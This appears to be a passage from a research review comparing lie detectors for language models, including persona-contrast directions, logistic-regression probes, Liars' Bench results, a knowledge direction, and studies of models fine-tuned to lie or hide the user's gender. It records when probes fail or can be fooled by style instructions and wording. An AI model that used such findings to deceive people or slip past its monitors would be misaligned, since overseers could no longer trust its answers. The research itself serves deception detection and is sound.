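The widened contrast beats the average single-dataset classifier on every test set. Its transfer score is 0.184 higher, with a 95% interval of 0.172 to 0.195. The interval covers only uncertainty about the test examples, not the effect of choosing different datasets or roles.

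Al Zami and colleagues also tested logistic regression on three persona coordinates. With the original roles, its transfer score at layer 40 was 0.639, below the 0.732 for full activations. Most of the conflict with the small-model results comes from the choice of layer and from the knowledge-report dataset, which Mahadik and Skapars did not use. Without that dataset, the three coordinates raised transfer from 0.728 to 0.888 at layer 20 but made almost no difference at layer 40, at 0.751 against 0.758. Coordinates from the widened set of roles scored 0.866 at layer 40 on all six datasets, while the fixed contrast between the same roles scored 0.916.

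### How sign flips affect the transfer score

The sycophancy contrast has a transfer score of 0.663, although its AUROC is above 0.94 on four of the six datasets. The plain average of its six AUROCs is 0.808. The transfer score is lower because it is computed with the contrast as the single input to a trained classifier.

A classifier with one input can choose only a scale, which does not affect the ranking, and a sign, which can reverse it. Suppose a contrast has an AUROC of $a_i$ on dataset $i$. If $a_i$ is above 0.5, a classifier trained there keeps the sign and scores $a_j$ on every other dataset $j$. If $a_i$ is below 0.5, the classifier learns that high scores mean honesty, reverses the sign, and scores $1-a_j$ everywhere else. With $k$ datasets, transfer is therefore

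$$T = \frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}
\begin{cases} a_j & \text{if } a_i > 0.5\\ 1-a_j & \text{if } a_i < 0.5 . \end{cases}$$

If the contrast doesn't invert on any dataset, the transfer score equals the plain average. The sycophancy contrast does invert on the knowledge reports, where its AUROC is 0.167. A classifier trained on those reports reverses the sign, so it averages 0.064 on the other five datasets, where the unreversed contrast averages 0.936. The inversion therefore lowers the transfer score both when the knowledge reports are the test set and when they are the training set.

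The second penalty would not apply to a contrast used as a stored pattern, because the choice of deceptive roles fixes its sign in advance. The plain average is therefore the better measure for that use. On Mistral, for example, the widened contrast has a transfer score of 0.810 and the original has 0.633, but the original scores 0.456 on harm-pressure choice, just low enough to trigger a flip. The plain averages are much closer, at 0.810 and 0.775.

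The comparison between the widened contrast and logistic regression on Llama does not have this problem, because the widened contrast scores above 0.5 on all six datasets.

### Why the lead may not come from the method

A classifier trained on a single dataset is a weak baseline for a contrast built from 25 roles, so Al Zami and colleagues also trained logistic regression on five datasets together and tested it on the sixth. Its average AUROC was 0.850, compared with 0.916 for the widened contrast. Without the knowledge reports, the averages were 0.915 and 0.917, too close to distinguish.

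So the advantage over a classifier trained on several kinds of lie depends on one dataset. Al Zami and colleagues had already seen the original contrast fail on that dataset when they designed the new roles, so it is a poor test of those roles. The widened contrast also scores only 0.912 on it, below the top of the range for random directions (0.926), and that score depends more on the wording of denials than on whether they are lies.

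The persona contrast has a practical advantage: unlike the pooled classifier, it does not need labelled lies. But the result gives little reason to think that averaging generalizes better than fitting weights, since much of the gap between 0.732 and 0.916 may come from variety in the training examples. Fitting logistic regression to the role-play responses would separate the two explanations, but Al Zami and colleagues do not report that experiment.

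The sycophancy contrast also raises doubt about what the directions respond to. It has no deceptive roles, yet without the knowledge reports it transfers at 0.936, better than the widened contrast and the pooled classifier. This may be because flatterers and liars both say what suits the situation. In the convincing game and instructed deception, for instance, the model lies because its prompt tells it to, so a measure of how readily it complies with a request could separate the two classes.

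But the roles also differ in honesty. Mahadik and Skapars describe the people pleaser as putting harmony ahead of accuracy, and the critic as putting honest assessment ahead of agreement. The contrast between the roles could contain a real honesty signal mixed with warmth, bluntness and other traits, and its high scores do not show which of these it uses.

### Would other roles have worked as well?

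To test whether the choice of roles matters, Al Zami and colleagues ran 35 random roles from the *Assistant Axis* collection through the same procedure and repeatedly divided them into arbitrary groups. Contrasts between 12 random roles and 13 others had a median transfer score of 0.524, and 97.5% scored below 0.828. The widened contrast scored 0.916, well above that, so a contrast between honest and deceptive roles works better than an arbitrary one.

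It is less clear whether the 10 added roles matter. Without any sign flips, they raised the average over the five Liars' Bench datasets from 0.798 to 0.899. About two thirds of that gain came from the knowledge reports. When Al Zami and colleagues instead started from random contrasts of 8 roles against 7 and added 10 more random roles to each, the average rose by at least as much in about one in six cases.

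No choice of added roles could have passed that test. Passing required a gain above 0.253, the 97.5th percentile of the gains from random contrasts. The original contrast started at 0.798, so reaching a perfect score of 1 would have been a gain of only 0.202. Random contrasts usually start lower and have more room to improve. Failing the test is therefore not evidence against the new roles, although their benefit remains unproven.

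Adding the sycophancy roles (flatterers and critics) to the original contrast is a more direct comparison. It left the same average almost unchanged, at 0.795. Without the knowledge reports, however, transfer rises from 0.880 to 0.919, about as much as with the 10 new roles. Outside the dataset they were designed for, the new roles therefore seem no more useful than the sycophancy roles.

### Mistral, Gemma and Qwen

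Al Zami and colleagues repeated the comparison on the other three Liars' Bench models, fixing the layer before they looked at the results. At the middle layer, the widened contrast transferred better than single-dataset logistic regression by 0.094 on Mistral and 0.175 on Gemma, but worse by 0.106 on Qwen. Liars' Bench has no knowledge reports for Gemma, so that dataset cannot explain the gain there, although it accounts for much of the gain on Llama.

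The table shows how much these results depend on the layer. Each cell gives the transfer scores of single-dataset logistic regression and the widened contrast, in that order. The outer columns are for layers about 5% of the model's depth before and after the middle.

| Model | Slightly earlier | Middle layer | Slightly later | Layers at which the contrast leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.768 / 0.927 | 0.732 / 0.916 | 0.716 / 0.903 | 16 of 16 |
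| Mistral | 0.638 / 0.850 | 0.716 / 0.810 | 0.656 / 0.646 | 9 of 16 |
| Gemma | 0.734 / 0.425 | 0.746 / 0.921 | 0.700 / 0.832 | 7 of 16 |
| Qwen | 0.545 / 0.425 | 0.559 / 0.453 | 0.531 / 0.478 | 6 of 16 |

Gemma's contrast drops from 0.921 at the middle layer to 0.425 just three layers earlier. Sign flips could account for part of the drop, but a user who picked that earlier layer would still have a poor detector on at least one dataset. The lead is insensitive to the choice of layer only on Llama.

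On Qwen, the widened contrast has an AUROC of 0.187 on the knowledge reports, which triggers a flip. The plain average of its AUROCs is 0.517, still below the 0.559 for logistic regression. Without the knowledge reports, the contrast averages 0.627 and logistic regression 0.608, but neither score is good.

Qwen also often failed to stay in role. The grader rated only 28% of its responses as fully in role, compared with 69% for Llama, 68% for Mistral and 96% for Gemma. Al Zami and colleagues built a second set of Qwen role-plays, moving the role from the system prompt to the user's message and telling the model to stay in character. The share in role rose to 69%, but transfer improved only from 0.453 to 0.469. They could not explain why transfer still failed.

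*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* gives one reason to expect such failures in general. It reports that the vector for a trait such as assertiveness changes with the persona the model has adopted, as does the accuracy of probes. A direction learned from a model playing spin doctors and whistleblowers may therefore be a poor match for an assistant that lies while otherwise behaving as it normally does. Averaging over many roles should help by cancelling what is specific to each, but only if the roles share a signal that is also present when the assistant lies.

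### Lies from outside the benchmark

Detectors might transfer within Liars' Bench partly because of the habits of the people who built it. Al Zami and colleagues therefore tested the Llama detectors on 1,730 lies and 498 honest answers that the UK AI Security Institute had collected from the same model, with system prompts that were new to every detector. For comparison, they used one classifier, a logistic regression trained at layer 40 on Zou and colleagues' contrasting honesty instructions.

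The widened contrast had an AUROC of 0.977 and the trained classifier 0.971. The difference of 0.006 has a 95% interval of 0.000 to 0.013, so Al Zami and colleagues treat the two as tied. The dataset also seems fairly easy, since contrasts between random groups of roles had a median AUROC of 0.804 on it and the best few exceeded 0.95.

A lie-detection competition in the summer of 2026 provided a harder test. Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026) describes the rules. Nine independent teams prepared the datasets, and many of the lies came from models fine-tuned to lie. The organizers ranked detectors by their average AUROC on test sets that competitors had not seen.

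Al Zami and colleagues fixed their procedure before scoring the test data and could read 8 of the 10 datasets. The trained classifier averaged 0.784 on those eight and the widened contrast averaged 0.705, which would have placed them 5th and 11th among the 30 published entries. The classifier scored higher on six of the eight datasets, with its largest leads on hallucinated citations (0.862 against 0.683) and two other sets from fine-tuned models.

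This is the clearest result in favour of logistic regression. The classifier was trained on only one kind of data, instructions to be honest or dishonest, so varied training data cannot explain its lead. But the main comparison left out the reasoning that some of the models wrote before answering. With that reasoning included, the widened contrast rose to 0.799, enough for third place. Al Zami and colleagues do not report the trained classifier's result with reasoning included, so its lead may not hold there.

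Cooney and colleagues' doubts about the beliefs of fine-tuned models apply here too. Doubtful labels would affect both methods, though not necessarily equally.

The competition also showed that linear probes built from labelled lies can fail on new lies even when they use averages instead of fitted weights. EleutherAI's team trained more than ten linear probes, mostly differences of means, on the organizers' development data. They did well on that data but often fell toward chance or inverted on new lies. When the team later tested five of its linear probes on a wider collection of datasets, each had a statistically significant inversion on at least one dataset.

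The team's final entry used one probe, and only on tool-use transcripts in which another model had found no checkable claims. The leading entries made more active use of the tested models. For example, the winner of the track that allowed access to activations asked each model to judge its own transcript.

### Lies caught at a 1% false-alarm rate

On the benchmark itself, the persona contrast does better both on AUROC and at strict thresholds. The table shows the share of lies each detector catches when the cutoff flags 1% or 10% of each dataset's own honest answers, averaged over the datasets for each model. Logistic regression is again the version trained on honesty instructions and read at the middle layer.

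| Model | Logistic regression, 1% | Widened contrast, 1% | Logistic regression, 10% | Widened contrast, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Mistral | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Gemma | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Qwen | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The contrast has a substantial advantage on Llama and Gemma, but it still misses more than half the lies on both models at the 1% cutoff. If one answer in 1,000 were a lie, a detector with the contrast's recall on Llama would raise about 21 false alarms for every lie it caught, compared with about 31 for logistic regression.

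Setting a separate cutoff for each dataset also requires answers from the same setting that are known to be honest. With a single cutoff taken from ordinary conversation, the widened contrast detected 41% of Llama's lies and logistic regression detected 28%. Each flagged about 3% of honest answers across the datasets. On the knowledge reports, the contrast had an AUROC of 0.912, but its balanced accuracy at that cutoff was 0.500, no better than flagging nothing.

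Part of the problem may be that averaging over a response dilutes a short lie. Al Zami and colleagues also scored each response by its single highest-scoring token. This raised the widened contrast's recall on Llama from 41% to 55% at the cutoff from ordinary conversation, while its AUROC rose only from 0.899 to 0.910. The reported balanced accuracy implies that false alarms also increased, from about 2.5% to almost 5% of honest answers.

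## Lies and honest denials in identical words

Much of the widened role-play contrast's lead on Llama comes from the harm-pressure knowledge reports, where 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. A rule that flags every denial as a lie therefore has an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations. Al Zami and colleagues devised a test that makes this rule useless by comparing lies and honest answers that consist of the same sentence.

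### Flagging denials instead of lies

The denial contrast compares the four new roles that falsely deny knowledge with the six new honest ones, and its results show why such a test is needed. At layer 40 of Llama, it had an AUROC of 0.919 on the knowledge reports. At the benchmark's threshold, its balanced accuracy was 0.910, while the original and widened contrasts flagged almost nothing.

At that threshold it flagged 88% of the lies, but also 95% of the honest denials. It flagged almost none of the answers in which Llama honestly said it knew. The balanced accuracy looks good only because honest denials are rare. About 128 of the 135 honest denials were flagged, which is 6% of all honest answers. If every honest answer had been a denial, the same rates would have given a balanced accuracy of about 0.47.

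The widened contrast seems to have the same weakness. When Al Zami and colleagues later increased the number of role-play questions from 30 to 150, its AUROC on the knowledge reports fell by 0.134. Most of the drop came from new questions to which an honest role truthfully answers "I don't know". These questions put denials on both sides of the contrast, so the difference between the averages contains less of the wording of a denial, which lowers the score.

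### The same sentence, true or false

In 190 of Llama's knowledge reports, the whole reply is "I do not know the answer." This is a lie in 78 of them and honest in the other 112. The activations still differ because they also carry information from the question, so a detector could in principle find a trace of whether the model knows the answer.

On these replies, the original, denial and widened contrasts had AUROCs of 0.715, 0.712 and 0.721. All three are below 0.733, which Al Zami and colleagues found to be the upper end of the central 95% of AUROCs for random directions on the same replies.

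Sampling error explains little of that width. With 78 lies and 112 honest answers, a detector that assigned its scores by lottery would have a standard error of about 0.043, and would exceed 0.58 only once in 40 tries. The rest comes from the geometry of the activations. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the average lie and the average honest answer in the test data, and $V$ the variance within each class, summed over all dimensions. In the Gaussian formula used earlier, the AUROC of a random direction $u$ depends on the ratio of $u\cdot\delta$ to $\sqrt{2\,u^{\top}\Sigma u}$. In $p$ dimensions, $u\cdot\delta$ is typically about $\lVert\delta\rVert/\sqrt p$ in size, and $u^{\top}\Sigma u$ is about $V/p$ if the variance is spread over many directions. The number of dimensions cancels, and the upper edge of the band is roughly

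$$\Phi\!\left(1.96\,\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sqrt{2V}}\right).$$

The band therefore measures how far apart the two classes lie overall, whatever the reason. An edge of 0.733 corresponds to $\lVert\delta\rVert^2\approx0.2V$. The edge on the full set of knowledge reports was 0.926, or $\lVert\delta\rVert^2\approx1.1V$, so fixing the words removes most of the separation but not all of it.

A direction that scores inside the band may still carry signal. By the same approximation, only 3% to 4% of random directions would match the three role-play contrasts, whose signs were also fixed in advance. With 150 questions, the widened contrast's score rose from 0.721 to 0.739, just past the edge of the band. Still, it is safer to conclude that these directions separate the identical replies no better than a lucky random direction would.

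The band is sometimes narrower. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which studies whether models represent being tested, reports that random directions scored close to 0.5 at every layer of six models. Their average should be near 0.5 anyway, because a direction and its reverse are equally likely, but the spread was narrow too. Those experiments drew only 10 directions per layer and read only the last token of each text, whereas the knowledge-report scores average over the reply. Researchers therefore need to measure the band separately for each dataset and way of reading the activations.

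### Building the knowledge direction

If a model falsely denies knowing something, the difference between its lie and an honest denial is whether it knows the answer. Al Zami and colleagues built a direction for that difference without using any lies that the model wrote:

1. Claude Opus, a model made by Anthropic, wrote 60 general-knowledge questions that a 70B model can answer with certainty. Llama answered all 70 candidates for this set correctly.
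2. Claude also wrote 60 questions that nobody can answer, about private, unrecorded details of real places.
3. The researchers put every question into the template of the knowledge reports, which gives four options and asks the model only whether it knows the answer.
4. They then filled in the model's reply, once with "I do not know the answer." and once with "I don't know the answer to the question." This gave 240 examples.
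5. They averaged the activations over each reply and subtracted the average for unanswerable questions from the average for known ones.

A high score means that the model seems to contain the answer it is denying. The vector is an ordinary difference of means, and only the choice of examples is new.

To see what the scripted replies achieve, suppose that the activation for question $q$ and reply $r$ is a sum of separate effects:

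$$x_{q,r} = a + k_q\,\kappa + g_q + w_r .$$

Here $k_q$ is 1 if the model knows the answer and 0 if it does not, $\kappa$ is the effect of knowing, $g_q$ covers everything else about the question, such as its topic, and $w_r$ is the effect of the reply's wording. Each reply follows every question, so its effect is the same on both sides and cancels:

$$d = \kappa + \left(\bar g_{\text{known}} - \bar g_{\text{unanswerable}}\right).$$

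The corresponding formula for role-play has an extra term for the average wording of deceptive roles minus that of honest ones.

The direction can still be sensitive to wording after the wording cancels from the difference. If $\kappa$ is not perpendicular to the effect of a denial, a projection onto $d$ picks up some of that effect, like the nuisance feature in Marks and Tegmark's argument. This happened on the full set of knowledge reports. Al Zami and colleagues measured the effect of wording by subtracting scripted claims of knowledge from scripted denials. When they removed that component from the knowledge direction, its AUROC dropped from 0.865 to 0.349.

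The 0.865 was also too high for a measure of knowledge alone. Llama knows the answer when it lies about not knowing, but also when it honestly says that it knows. A perfect detector of knowledge would give all these replies the same high score and rank only the 135 honest denials lower. Counting ties as half, its AUROC would be

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{1865}{2000}+\frac{135}{2000}\approx0.53 .$$

Knowing an answer is a sign of lying only when the reply is a denial, so Al Zami and colleagues count only the results on denials as evidence for the knowledge direction.

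### Results on four models

The table gives AUROCs at the middle layer of each model. The logistic regression is the one trained on Zou and colleagues' contrasting honesty instructions. Liars' Bench supplies ready-made identical replies for Llama and Mistral. Al Zami and colleagues rebuilt a comparable set for Qwen from the raw files, but for Gemma they could match only the opening sentence of the reply.

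| Model (lies / honest) | Logistic regression | Original contrast | Denial contrast | Widened contrast | Knowledge direction | Top of random band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (78 / 112) | 0.779 | 0.715 | 0.712 | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral (494 / 729) | 0.766 | 0.784 | 0.647 | 0.760 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen (435 / 128) | 0.543 | 0.504 | 0.550 | 0.518 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma (34 / 85) | 0.481 | 0.484 | 0.530 | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

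On Llama, the knowledge direction is clearly above the band but does about as well as logistic regression. The difference is 0.014, with a 95% interval from −0.018 to 0.044. On Mistral, which has many more examples, the knowledge direction scores 0.073 higher than logistic regression, with an interval from 0.053 to 0.095. The knowledge direction is above the band at 15 of 16 layers on Llama and at all 16 on Mistral.

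The other two models add little evidence. Qwen's score of 0.602 has an interval of 0.545 to 0.655, which includes the edge of the band. Gemma's score of 0.585 is inside the band, but with only 34 lies, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.06, so the test could easily miss a real effect. On a slightly larger set of Gemma's denials with varied wording, the direction's ranking was inverted, with an AUROC of 0.378. A weak signal would not explain that result, because the interval of 0.275 to 0.489 is entirely below 0.5.

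The role-play contrasts also do better on Mistral than on Llama. The original contrast scores 0.784, above both the band and logistic regression, so role-play directions detect something besides wording. The denial contrast, designed for this kind of lie, scores only 0.647 on Mistral's identical replies and flags 99.8% of its honest denials.

Several checks suggest that the knowledge direction does not depend on the details of how it was built. A second set of questions gave a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the original and an AUROC of 0.796 on Llama's identical replies. A version built without the benchmark's template scored 0.794 on Llama and 0.837 on Mistral. Al Zami and colleagues also divided the same 120 questions into groups with equal numbers of known and unanswerable questions, in 1,000 different ways, and none produced a direction that scored as high as the original.

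However, the lies and honest denials still answer different questions. Questions that a model can answer probably concern better-known subjects or use more familiar terms, and a direction's readings could depend on that familiarity rather than on whether the model knows the answer. The training questions have the same problem, since a classifier given only their text could tell known from unanswerable questions 95% of the time, and 86% in the second set. The training contrast also doesn't quite match the test, because the benchmark's honest denials concern questions that have answers the model doesn't know, rather than unanswerable questions.

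Within one model, a lie and an honest denial in identical words must follow different prompts or questions, and no choice of examples can completely remove that difference. If all the text were the same, the activations would be too, and a detector could not tell the two apart. Researchers can balance topic and difficulty across the two classes, but they have to change the model to vary what it knows while keeping the text the same.

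### Models trained to hide the user's gender

The gender-secret models in Liars' Bench, which deny knowing the user's gender, come closer to such a test. They follow a design from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), in which the training answers consistently suit a user of one gender. Their lies and honest answers are both denials, so flagging denials does not distinguish them.

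Al Zami and colleagues recomputed the knowledge direction for each fine-tuned model and scored that model's activations. They also ran the same transcripts through the original model, which had never learned the secret. If a detector also separates the classes using the original model's activations, the text must contain enough information to do so. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for a similar baseline: training the same probe on a randomly initialized copy of the network to measure how much of the probe's accuracy comes from the input alone.

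On Llama, the knowledge direction had an AUROC of 0.861 in the fine-tuned model and 0.629 in the original. The fine-tuned result is just above the random band, which extends to 0.824. The version that avoids the benchmark's template scored 0.747, inside the band. Logistic regression trained on honesty instructions scored 0.524, and the widened role-play contrast scored 0.547.

On Mistral, the knowledge direction scored 0.440, logistic regression 0.400 and the widened contrast 0.406, although the knowledge direction had scored higher on Mistral's identical replies than on Llama's. One explanation is that the direction detects general knowledge but not a secret instilled by fine-tuning. In that case, Llama's result may reflect topic, which also differs between the lies and the honest answers. Another explanation is that Mistral never acquired the belief it was trained to deny.

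The tests by Cooney and colleagues mentioned earlier give some support to the second explanation. They used new tasks, such as translating a first-person sentence into French, where some word forms depend on the speaker's gender. A Liars' Bench model trained to treat the user as male did so in 49% of cases, while the models Cooney and colleagues trained used the intended gender in 60% of cases on Qwen 3.5 and 78% on Qwen 3.6. Even a model with a firm belief would score below 100%, because it could complete some of the tasks without using the belief. But the 49% rate is a reason to doubt that the model held the belief, and this doubt applies to Llama as well as Mistral.

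Results on newer models do not clearly favour either family of detector. On the lie-detection competition's two gender-hiding datasets, logistic regression had AUROCs of 0.895 and 0.814, above the random bands' upper limits of 0.852 and 0.813. The sum of the widened contrast and the knowledge direction scored 0.771 and 0.798, both within the bands.

Cooney and colleagues compared denials about gender with honest denials about details such as the user's age or hair colour. A probe trained on contrasting honesty instructions had a balanced accuracy close to chance, even when the model was instructed to keep the secret in a system prompt rather than fine-tuned to do so. A probe applied to the model's answer to "did you lie?" reached 0.85 with such a prompt, but did worse on models trained to keep the secret.

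### What the training examples must hold fixed

Results on the identical replies may also explain why two detectors from the same family can behave differently. Zou and colleagues' contrast pairs have the same reply on both sides, so a detector trained on them cannot use the reply's words to separate the two classes. Training logistic regression on Llama's own lies and honest answers instead improved its performance on the benchmark overall, but Al Zami and colleagues found that its AUROC on the identical replies fell from 0.779 to 0.686, below the edge of the band. The difference of means shows a similar pattern on Llama.

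| Training replies | Difference of means | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Same words on both sides | 0.793 (scripted denials) | 0.779 (honesty instructions) |
| Different words | 0.721 (widened role-play contrast) | 0.686 (Llama's own lies) |

The four training sets differ in much more than wording, so this is not a controlled experiment. On Mistral, the original role-play contrast also beat logistic regression trained on honesty instructions. But on Llama, the choice of training examples mattered more than the choice between averaging and fitting weights.

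Both averaging and fitting weights can reflect any difference between the two groups of training examples, so the examples must differ only in what the researcher wants to detect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this for logistic regression with a game in which a model should report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival.

When the model talks to an ally, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so a classifier fitted only to those conversations could have learned either one. In a version of Gemma-2-9B that always lied to rivals, such a classifier had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in conversations with rivals, equivalent to 0.994 for the answer the game called for. Adding conversations with rivals, labelled with the true bit, to the training data raised the AUROC for the true bit to 1.000. This second classifier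 had about twice as many training examples, and because the prompt states the bit, it may only have found a stored copy of the prompt. Still, the first result shows that a classifier can fail almost completely when two possible labels agree throughout its training data.

Even when true and false replies use the same words, a detector may be responding to differences in their prompts. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected true answers that Llama gave as an ordinary assistant and false answers that it gave while playing characters such as a flat-earther. A logistic regression trained on contrasting honesty instructions separated them with an AUROC of 0.862. But the false answers could be identified from the system prompt alone, and when the researchers put both kinds of answer under the character's prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.438.

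Changing the training data while still using logistic regression fixed much of this. In some of the new examples, a system prompt ordered the model to answer incorrectly, and either the correct or the incorrect answer followed. The labels depended only on whether the answer was correct, so following the instruction no longer correlated with telling the truth. This classifier scored 0.976 with both answers under the character's prompt.

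Another kind of control uses deceptive-sounding text that isn't meant to deceive anyone. *Position* (2026), a paper that asks for stronger evidence in research on human-like misalignment, describes a test of existing trained deception probes on sarcasm, actors rehearsing a deceptive line, and translations of such a line. The probes often flagged these honest examples as deceptive. Researchers could also add such examples to the training data, so that deceptive wording is no longer a reliable sign of deception there.

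## How training prompts affect what a detector learns

Many deception datasets label an example as deceptive because its prompt told the model to deceive. A detector built on such data may learn to recognize lying, the instruction to lie, or a writing style the instruction produces. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tried to distinguish these by changing the writing style and by examining answers in which the model failed to lie. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, varied the instructions. Both studies used logistic regression, so they provide only indirect evidence about the difference of means.

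### Eight changes of style

Kumar studied four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once with a system prompt to answer honestly and once with a prompt to give a deliberately false answer. Logistic regression on the activation at the answer's last token had an AUROC of at least 0.998 at each model's best layer.

Kumar then added a style instruction to both prompts, such as "Respond entirely in the style of a pirate", and scored 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers per style without retraining the probe.

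| Style | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Pirate | 0.499 | 0.862 | 0.672 | 0.544 |
| Shakespearean | 0.657 | 0.865 | 0.643 | 0.534 |
| Childlike | 0.727 | 0.675 | 0.568 | 0.441 |
| Formal academic | 0.820 | 0.771 | 0.638 | 0.482 |
| Slang | 0.681 | 0.823 | 0.592 | 0.476 |
| Robotic | 0.618 | 0.542 | 0.579 | 0.429 |
| Poetic | 0.667 | 0.785 | 0.613 | 0.487 |
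| Sarcastic | 0.547 | 0.747 | 0.566 | 0.489 |
| Average of the eight | 0.652 | 0.759 | 0.609 | 0.485 |

To cause these drops, the styles must have shrunk the gap between honest and deceptive answers along the probe's direction, or added enough variation to obscure it. Moving every activation by the same vector would change all the scores equally and leave their ranking the same. Kumar suggests that the probes had learned surface cues, and that larger models overwrite more of those cues because they follow style instructions more closely.

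To see whether broader training would help, Kumar added pirate, formal, robotic and poetic answers to the training data and tested the new probes on the other four styles.

| Unseen style | 4B, plain training | 4B, four styles added | 27B, plain training | 27B, four styles added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespearean | 0.881 | 0.993 | 0.902 | 0.999 |
| Childlike | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
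| Slang | 0.981 | 0.988 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Sarcastic | 0.804 | 0.937 | 0.793 | 0.932 |
| Average | 0.916 | 0.979 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

Nearly nine-tenths of the recovery Kumar reports on the 27B model, from 0.485 to 0.983, happened without any change to the training examples. The plain probe in the second experiment already averages 0.921 on the same four styles, so the added styles account for only the last 0.06. The main reported difference between the plain probes in the two experiments is the layer, which Kumar chose again for the second experiment, moving from 27 to 34. Kumar nevertheless concludes that the fragility came entirely from narrow training data. The 4B model's plain probe also improved between the experiments, from 0.778 to 0.916 on these styles, and Kumar gives no reason for that.

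In the second experiment, adding styles helped, mostly with Shakespearean and sarcastic answers. The collapse at 27B also seems to have been specific to one probe at one layer, because at the new layer the 27B model's plain probe is as robust as the 4B model's.

### Being told to deceive and deceiving

When the deceptive prompt told the models to lie, 29% to 41% of their responses still contained the correct answer, depending on the model. Kumar kept these failed lies in the data and scored them separately. On the 4B model, the AUROC was 0.998 for successful lies and 0.999 for failed ones. On the 27B model, it was 1.000 and 0.998.

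A detector of false answers could not separate the "failed" lies from the honest answers with an AUROC of 0.998. Kumar sorted the answers with a simple text match, which makes mistakes. For example, a reply that named World War II counted as a successful lie because the recorded answer was "WWII". If a share $q$ of the "failed" lies were really false, a perfect detector of falsehood would rank those above the honest answers and the rest level with them, for an AUROC of $(1+q)/2$. Reaching 0.998 would require nearly all the "failed" lies to be mislabeled.

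The probes therefore respond to something that the deceptive prompt causes whether or not a lie follows. Kumar considers two possibilities, an intention to deceive and a simple trace of the prompt, and thinks the identical scores make the trace more likely. Two other results support this view. In all four models, the probes reached an AUROC above 0.98 within the first fifth of the layers, which seems early for a decision about how to answer. And a classifier given only the words of the answers scored at most about 0.56, so vocabulary can't explain the separation between the classes, although length or punctuation might have helped.

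The style experiment does not show whether a detector has learned to detect lying or the instruction to lie. The same two instructions, to answer honestly or to give a false answer, came before every style, so a detector of the instruction would carry over to a new style just as well as a detector of lying.

Jayabahu gives a formula for how closely the two labels agree. Let $r_H$ and $r_D$ be the rates at which the model lies under the honest and the deceptive instruction. With equal numbers of each, "told to lie" and "lied" agree on a share

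$$\gamma = \tfrac12\left[(1-r_H)+r_D\right]$$

of the examples. On Kumar's 27B data $r_D$ is about 0.616. If the model never lied under the honest prompt, the labels agree on 81% of examples, and a perfect detector of the instruction would have an AUROC of 0.86 for lies. A detector can therefore look respectable on such data without responding to lying at all, and only the failed lies expose it.

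Jayabahu also tested a case without lies, in which Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B received honest or deceptive instructions, followed by an inserted reply that made no claim about the secret bit. Logistic regression still distinguished the two kinds of instructions, with an AUROC of 0.989 to 1.000 when training and test examples shared episodes of the game, and 0.66 to 0.95 when both the episodes and the wording of the instructions were new. When the models wrote their own answers, probes trained on the instructions did not rank lies consistently. Among answers given under the deceptive instruction, the AUROC for ranking compliant answers above non-compliant ones was 0.607 for one probe and 0.080 for another.

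### How many dimensions the signal occupies

Kumar also asked whether deception lies along one direction or several. Logistic regression scored between 0.609 and 0.804 using only the first principal component of the activations, between 0.908 and 0.990 using the first five, and at least 0.994 using 50. Kumar considers this decisive evidence against the idea that a single direction encodes deception.

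The experiment shows only that the honest-deceptive difference is not the largest source of variation in these activations, whereas pleasantness was in Zou and colleagues' utility data. PCA finds the first component without using the labels. A logistic regression on all the activations also computes its score along one direction, $w$, and that direction reached 0.998 or better. The experiment does not measure how well the difference of means would do, because that direction need not be close to the first component.

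Kumar's other test of dimensionality was almost certain to give a negative result. Kumar took the difference between the deceptive and honest activations for each question, ran PCA on these differences, and compared the result with PCA after reversing the signs of random differences. No component had more variance than its counterpart in the random version. As with Zou and colleagues' alternating signs, subtracting the average difference $m$ leaves PCA with only the covariance $\Sigma$ of the real differences. Random signs bring the average close to zero, so the covariance becomes nearly $mm^\top+\Sigma$, which has at least as much variance in every direction. The larger $m$ is, the further the real components fall short. If PCA doesn't subtract the average, reversing the signs doesn't change the result.

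Kumar ran the test on three datasets and their combination, at two model sizes. The first component's variance never exceeded the threshold, as the algebra predicts, and ranged from 0.798 to 1.000 times its value. The result is therefore not evidence against a shared direction.

### Two thousand probes

Natarajan and colleagues varied the training prompts directly. Following Zou and colleagues, they paired contrasting honesty instructions and inserted the same factual statement as the reply to both. They labelled each example by the instruction the model had received. They left out the last five tokens of each reply so that the probe would use activations from before the statement became clearly true or false.

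They trained about 2,000 logistic regression probes on Gemma 2 9B, using different combinations of four choices, and ran an analysis of variance to see how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained. They repeated this on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Choice | Options on Gemma | Variance explained, Gemma | Variance explained, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair of system prompts | Wordings of the honest and deceptive instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
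| Layer | 20, 25 or 31 | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training facts | The original set or 11 others | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | Five rules for which to read | 0.6% | 0.3% |

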